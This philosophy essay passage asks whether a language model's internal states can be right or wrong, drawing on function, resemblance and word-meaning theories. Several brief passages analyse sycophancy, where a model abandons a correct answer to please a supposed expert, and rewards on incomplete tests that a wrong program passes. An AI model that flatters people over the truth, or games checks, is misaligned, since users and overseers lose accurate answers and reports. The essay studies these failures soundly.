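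Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model can have an ultimate function as well as the immediate one of predicting tokens. There are many more descriptions than situations. A writer could describe the same picture as "22 blue dots and 9 yellow ones", "31 dots, all blue except nine" or in hundreds of other ways. A network that memorised what follows each wording would need far more capacity than one that computed the numbers and predicted from them. Training therefore favours states that track the situation being described.

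Coelho Mollo and Millière's best example is Othello-GPT. The model's state for a square helped it predict legal moves by carrying information about the disc there, so on their view the state has the function of tracking that disc. The state is wrong if it marks the opponent's disc as the player's own. They claim this only for limited domains, since most text has no fixed rules like those of a game.

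Ordinary text also differs from Othello moves because it doesn't determine the situation it describes. The moves determine the board, so a state that tracks what they imply also tracks the board. But if a report says that 22 of the 31 dots on a page are blue when only 9 are, its next sentence will probably say that most of them are blue. A model predicts this sentence better by tracking the report than by tracking the page. Prediction thus seems to select for states about the situation a text describes, whether or not that situation exists. These states can be wrong, for example if the model loses count, but the error is about the description rather than the page.

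Adding pictures to the training doesn't necessarily change this. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions. If it had trained on the puzzle book, a misprinted caption would have been the correct match for its page. They conclude that access to images is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to be about the world; what counts as success in training matters more.

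### What human approval selects for

Post-training can change what counts as success. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always choose the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. Developers then use direct preference optimization to make the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. States that help the model give true answers are strengthened for that reason, and so acquire the function of tracking the relevant facts. The model may still be inaccurate afterwards, because a state can have this function and often fail to perform it, just as a weak heart has the function of pumping blood even though it pumps poorly.

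Grindrod finds it odd that training on preferences, a marginal procedure, could determine whether a model's states have content, because models were already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having content doesn't depend on being impressive. Some simple animals have states with content, and a complicated system might have none.

This is a good reply, but its judges are imagined, and real judges can reward only what they believe to be true. Suppose that people compare "Most of the dots are blue" with "Most of the dots are yellow" for 1,000 pictures. They choose correctly for 950, but for the other 50 they wrongly choose the colour with the bigger dots. A model that judges by the number of dots gives the preferred answer 950 times, while a model that predicts what people will choose gives it all 1,000 times. Training will favour the second method if the model can learn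 it.

A defender of the argument could say that people approved of most answers because they were true. A state that tracks number survived because it gave the right answer 950 times, so it represents number. In the other 50 cases, the state is correct and the people are wrong. But if the model also develops a state that responds to the size of the dots when people are likely to be misled, that state survived for a different reason and has different content. Approval could therefore select for both kinds of state in one model, and researchers would have to find out which one produced a given answer.

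The sycophantic answers that Ying and colleagues studied are a practical example. When a model abandons a correct answer to agree with a supposed expert, it may be using a state that tracks approval, though the study's probes don't establish where that state came from.

A state may also survive post-training without contributing to it. Developers keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, so many states probably persist because nothing changed them. On the function theory, these states would keep whatever content they had before. To find out which states the preferences selected, researchers could train separate copies of one base model on accurate, mistaken and random judgements, then compare the results. A state that appears or grows stronger only with accurate judgements would be a good candidate for tracking the facts.

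Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He treats a language model as something people learn from, like a map, and argues that it represents a class of "appropriate" texts. The model's makers define this class, partly by training the model to produce texts that a reward model rates highly. However, his question is about the whole model as a tool. A tool for producing appropriate texts could still contain states that track facts, especially if its makers consider false texts inappropriate.

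### What checkable answers select for

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check a model's answer without relying on human judgment. For 22 + 9, training rewards the model for answering 31 and not for answering 32, however convincing its explanation for 32. Because the reward depends on correctness rather than approval, this training provides a stronger case that the model has states whose function is to get something right.

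Rewarding a model for correct answers to arithmetic word problems can select for states that track quantities, but it gives the model no reason to connect "blue" with blue things. Suppose the problem is to find the total number of dots on a page with 22 blue dots and 9 yellow ones. The correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the page exists, and it would earn the same reward if the dots were red and green.

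The reward also depends on the final answer, not on the steps that led to it. Millière and Buckner report that whether a model's written reasoning is valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answer is correct. Some models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical reasoning. So if a model writes "that leaves 9 yellow dots" before giving the right answer, we can't assume that training selected the state behind this sentence for its accuracy.

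Checks can also be incomplete. Suppose a model must write a program that returns "true" when most items in a list are blue, and every test list has an odd number of items, each blue or yellow. A program that returns "true" when at least half are blue passes every test, because an odd number of items can't be split equally. It fails only when there are equal numbers of each color, such as 15 blue and 15 yellow. The reward is therefore the same for "most" and "at least half", just as flies and bees look alike to the frog.

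Rewards for approval cover much more of the world than rewards for checkable answers, but unlike those rewards, they don't separate what is true from what people believe. Many models are trained with both, so we shouldn't expect a single answer to whether a model's states can be right or wrong.

Both kinds of reward usually apply to a whole answer, not to the individual words in it. According to *Making AI Intelligible (2024)*, the philosopher David Papineau thinks we should assign contents to whole beliefs and desires first, and only then to their component concepts, if there are any. This view suits a model rewarded for complete answers. It also means that a reward for "Most of the dots are blue" doesn't determine how the model represents "most".

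### Maps and the cities they resemble

Millière and Buckner describe a different theory of mental content, on which a set of internal states represents a domain if the relations among the states mirror relations in the domain. Similarly, the distances between symbols on a map of Lisbon match the distances between places. For example, the states for colour words in a model trained on text might be arranged the way people arrange colours.

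Such matches are very common, so defenders of the theory, including Shea, require that the system exploit the match, meaning that its success at some task depends on it. Othello-GPT meets this requirement because changing its internal board changes the moves it predicts.

A text-only model is harder to assess. Its arrangement of colour words may match the colours, but it also matches how people use the words, and its task is to predict that use. If the match with usage fully explains the model's success, the match with the colours may be a by-product. A defender could reply that the two explanations are compatible, because people use colour words as they do because of the colours. Even so, we have to specify which task the model is performing before we can say which match explains its success. The training history again seems the best guide.

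Ruyant's discussion of maps shows why resemblance alone also can't explain error. An inaccurate map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon. If a map represented whatever it most resembled, a bad enough map of Lisbon would be an accurate map of somewhere else, or a map of nowhere. Using an accurate map of Lisbon to navigate Brussels is a different mistake, which Ruyant calls misuse. Telling these mistakes apart requires knowing which city the map is for, and resemblance doesn't determine that.

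Cameron Buckner has proposed explaining what a state represents by how the system would learn in future, rather than by its history. He holds that a state represents whatever it would indicate more reliably as the system corrected its own errors. If the frog learned to ignore bees, its state would be about flies. The theory suits animals that keep learning, but it is harder to apply to a language model whose weights stay fixed once people start using it.

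### Meaning in the words and not in the states

Grindrod thinks that explaining a language model's output doesn't require finding content inside the model. He distinguishes theories of how mental states get their meaning from theories of how words do, and argues that theories of word meaning fit language models better because the models use a language that already exists.

One of the two theories Grindrod applies is Millikan's account of language. She holds that a word or grammatical form persists because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. A statement, for example, has the function of giving the hearer a true belief. It has this function even when it fails, and the speaker doesn't need to have any particular thought in mind. Grindrod argues that a model's words belong to the same line of descent as ours, because training makes the model sensitive to what explains how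 people use those words. The ant's trail in the sand, by contrast, has its shape only by coincidence.

The other theory is Gareth Evans's account of names. Some people, whom Evans calls producers, deal directly with the thing named and add to the shared information about it. Consumers use the name by relying on that information, as everyone now does with "Aristotle". Grindrod thinks language models are only ever consumers. They therefore depend on people, as all consumers do.

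If Grindrod is right, a chatbot's sentence about the dots can be false even if nothing inside the chatbot can be. That is enough for a user who wants to dispute the answer, but not for a psychologist, whose tests of "most" concern the states that produce an answer. On his account, a model that subtracts and a model that compares directly could produce the same sentence with the same meaning.

### Errors that matter to someone

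Some philosophers would object that a state's function provides only a standard that outsiders can apply to it. In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) requires states that can be correct or incorrect "for the system itself". He associates understanding with being committed to a claim, responding to reasons and being able, at least in principle, to recognise one's own mistakes.

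Krzanowski imagines a person who consciously and intentionally copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. He concludes that consciousness and goals are not enough for meaning, so a language model wouldn't mean anything just because it had them. In his view, current models optimise probabilities and have nothing that would commit them to the truth of what they produce, even after training on human feedback.

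The example supports the claim that consciousness isn't sufficient, but it doesn't show that commitment is necessary. A frog may never recognise that it has swallowed a bee by mistake. If its state still misrepresented the bee, then a state can be wrong without the system caring or finding out. Krzanowski could answer that the frog only pursues a goal and doesn't make judgements. The disagreement would then be partly about which kind of content is meant. His standard seems appropriate for belief and understanding, which Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly do not claim for language models. It is too demanding for an infant's number estimates, or for most of what psychologists call representations.

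### When the verb is wrong

Millière and Buckner describe a test for misrepresentation that uses subject-verb agreement. The test can be applied in four steps to a sentence such as "The key to the cabinets is missing."

1. Researchers train a probe to read from the activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.
2. They give the model "The key to the cabinets" and it continues with "are", which is wrong because "key" is singular.
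3. They apply the probe to the activation behind this answer, and it reads "plural".
4. They change the activation until the probe reads "singular", leaving the other information as it was. The model now continues with "is".

This is evidence that the model made the mistake because it represented the subject as plural. If the probe had read "singular" in the third step, the mistake would probably have arisen later, when the model chose the verb.

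The test works only if the state is about the subject in the first place, and the four steps fit other contents equally well.

| What the state might represent | Is "plural" correct here? | Where the mistake lies |
|---|---|---|
| The number of the subject | No | In the state |
| The number of the nearest noun | Yes | In using this state to choose the verb |
| The number of the verb the model is about to produce | Yes | In an earlier step |

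Under the second hypothesis, the state is accurate, because the nearest noun, "cabinets", is plural. Under the third, it correctly predicts "are". Changing the state would restore the right verb under all three hypotheses. As with the fly and the bee, one could also say that the state represents "a plural subject, or a singular subject with a plural noun close by", and then it would never be wrong.

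More sentences would help show what the state usually responds to. For instance, they might rule out the nearest noun if the state normally ignores it. But they can't establish whether an exception is an error or part of the content. Harding's account of representation includes a condition about misrepresentation. Millière and Buckner, following the philosopher David Chalmers, treat that condition as a check that researchers can run once they have a theory of content that specifies what the state is supposed to track.

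The function theory can supply this. Verbs in the training text usually agree with their subjects, so a state that tracked the subject's number helped the model predict them. Millière and Buckner think that prediction puts strong pressure on a model to track such grammatical features. On this theory, the state in the example has the function of tracking the subject's number and is wrong about "key". The model didn't need training on truth to get a state that can be wrong in this way, because the subject is part of the text.

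### Tests on a model that nobody trained for truth

Tests designed for people may still apply to language models even though nobody designed the models around truth, because evolution didn't design animals around truth either. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that an animal may do better with a predator detector that gives many false alarms than with one that misses a single predator. The detector is still about predators, because it was selected for dealing with them. So the important difference between animals and base models is that a base model succeeds or fails only at predicting text.

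Some tests give the same result whether or not a model's states represent anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model whose randomly set weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. On their view, its states represent nothing, because no training selected them. Yet it would have the same activations as the trained model and give the same answers, so researchers running the proposed experiment with "more" and "most" would find subtraction in both models or in neither. The experiment can show which procedure a model follows, but researchers need the training history to say what the numbers in that procedure are about.

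For the same reason, the function theory won't settle whether "more" and "most" differ in meaning. On two-colour displays, training would reward the same answers for both words. The states that produce those answers would have the function of tracking the same fact, even if the model computed it differently for each word.

The contents that the tests can reveal depend on the model. In the text-only version of the experiment, the quantities are in the list of words that the base model reads. Even on Butlin's original argument, the model could therefore have states that are right or wrong about those quantities, provided that tracking such quantities helped it predict its training text. The experiment could not show that the model's state for "blue" is about the colour. To claim that, researchers would need evidence that some part of the training rewarded the model for getting the colours of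 things right.
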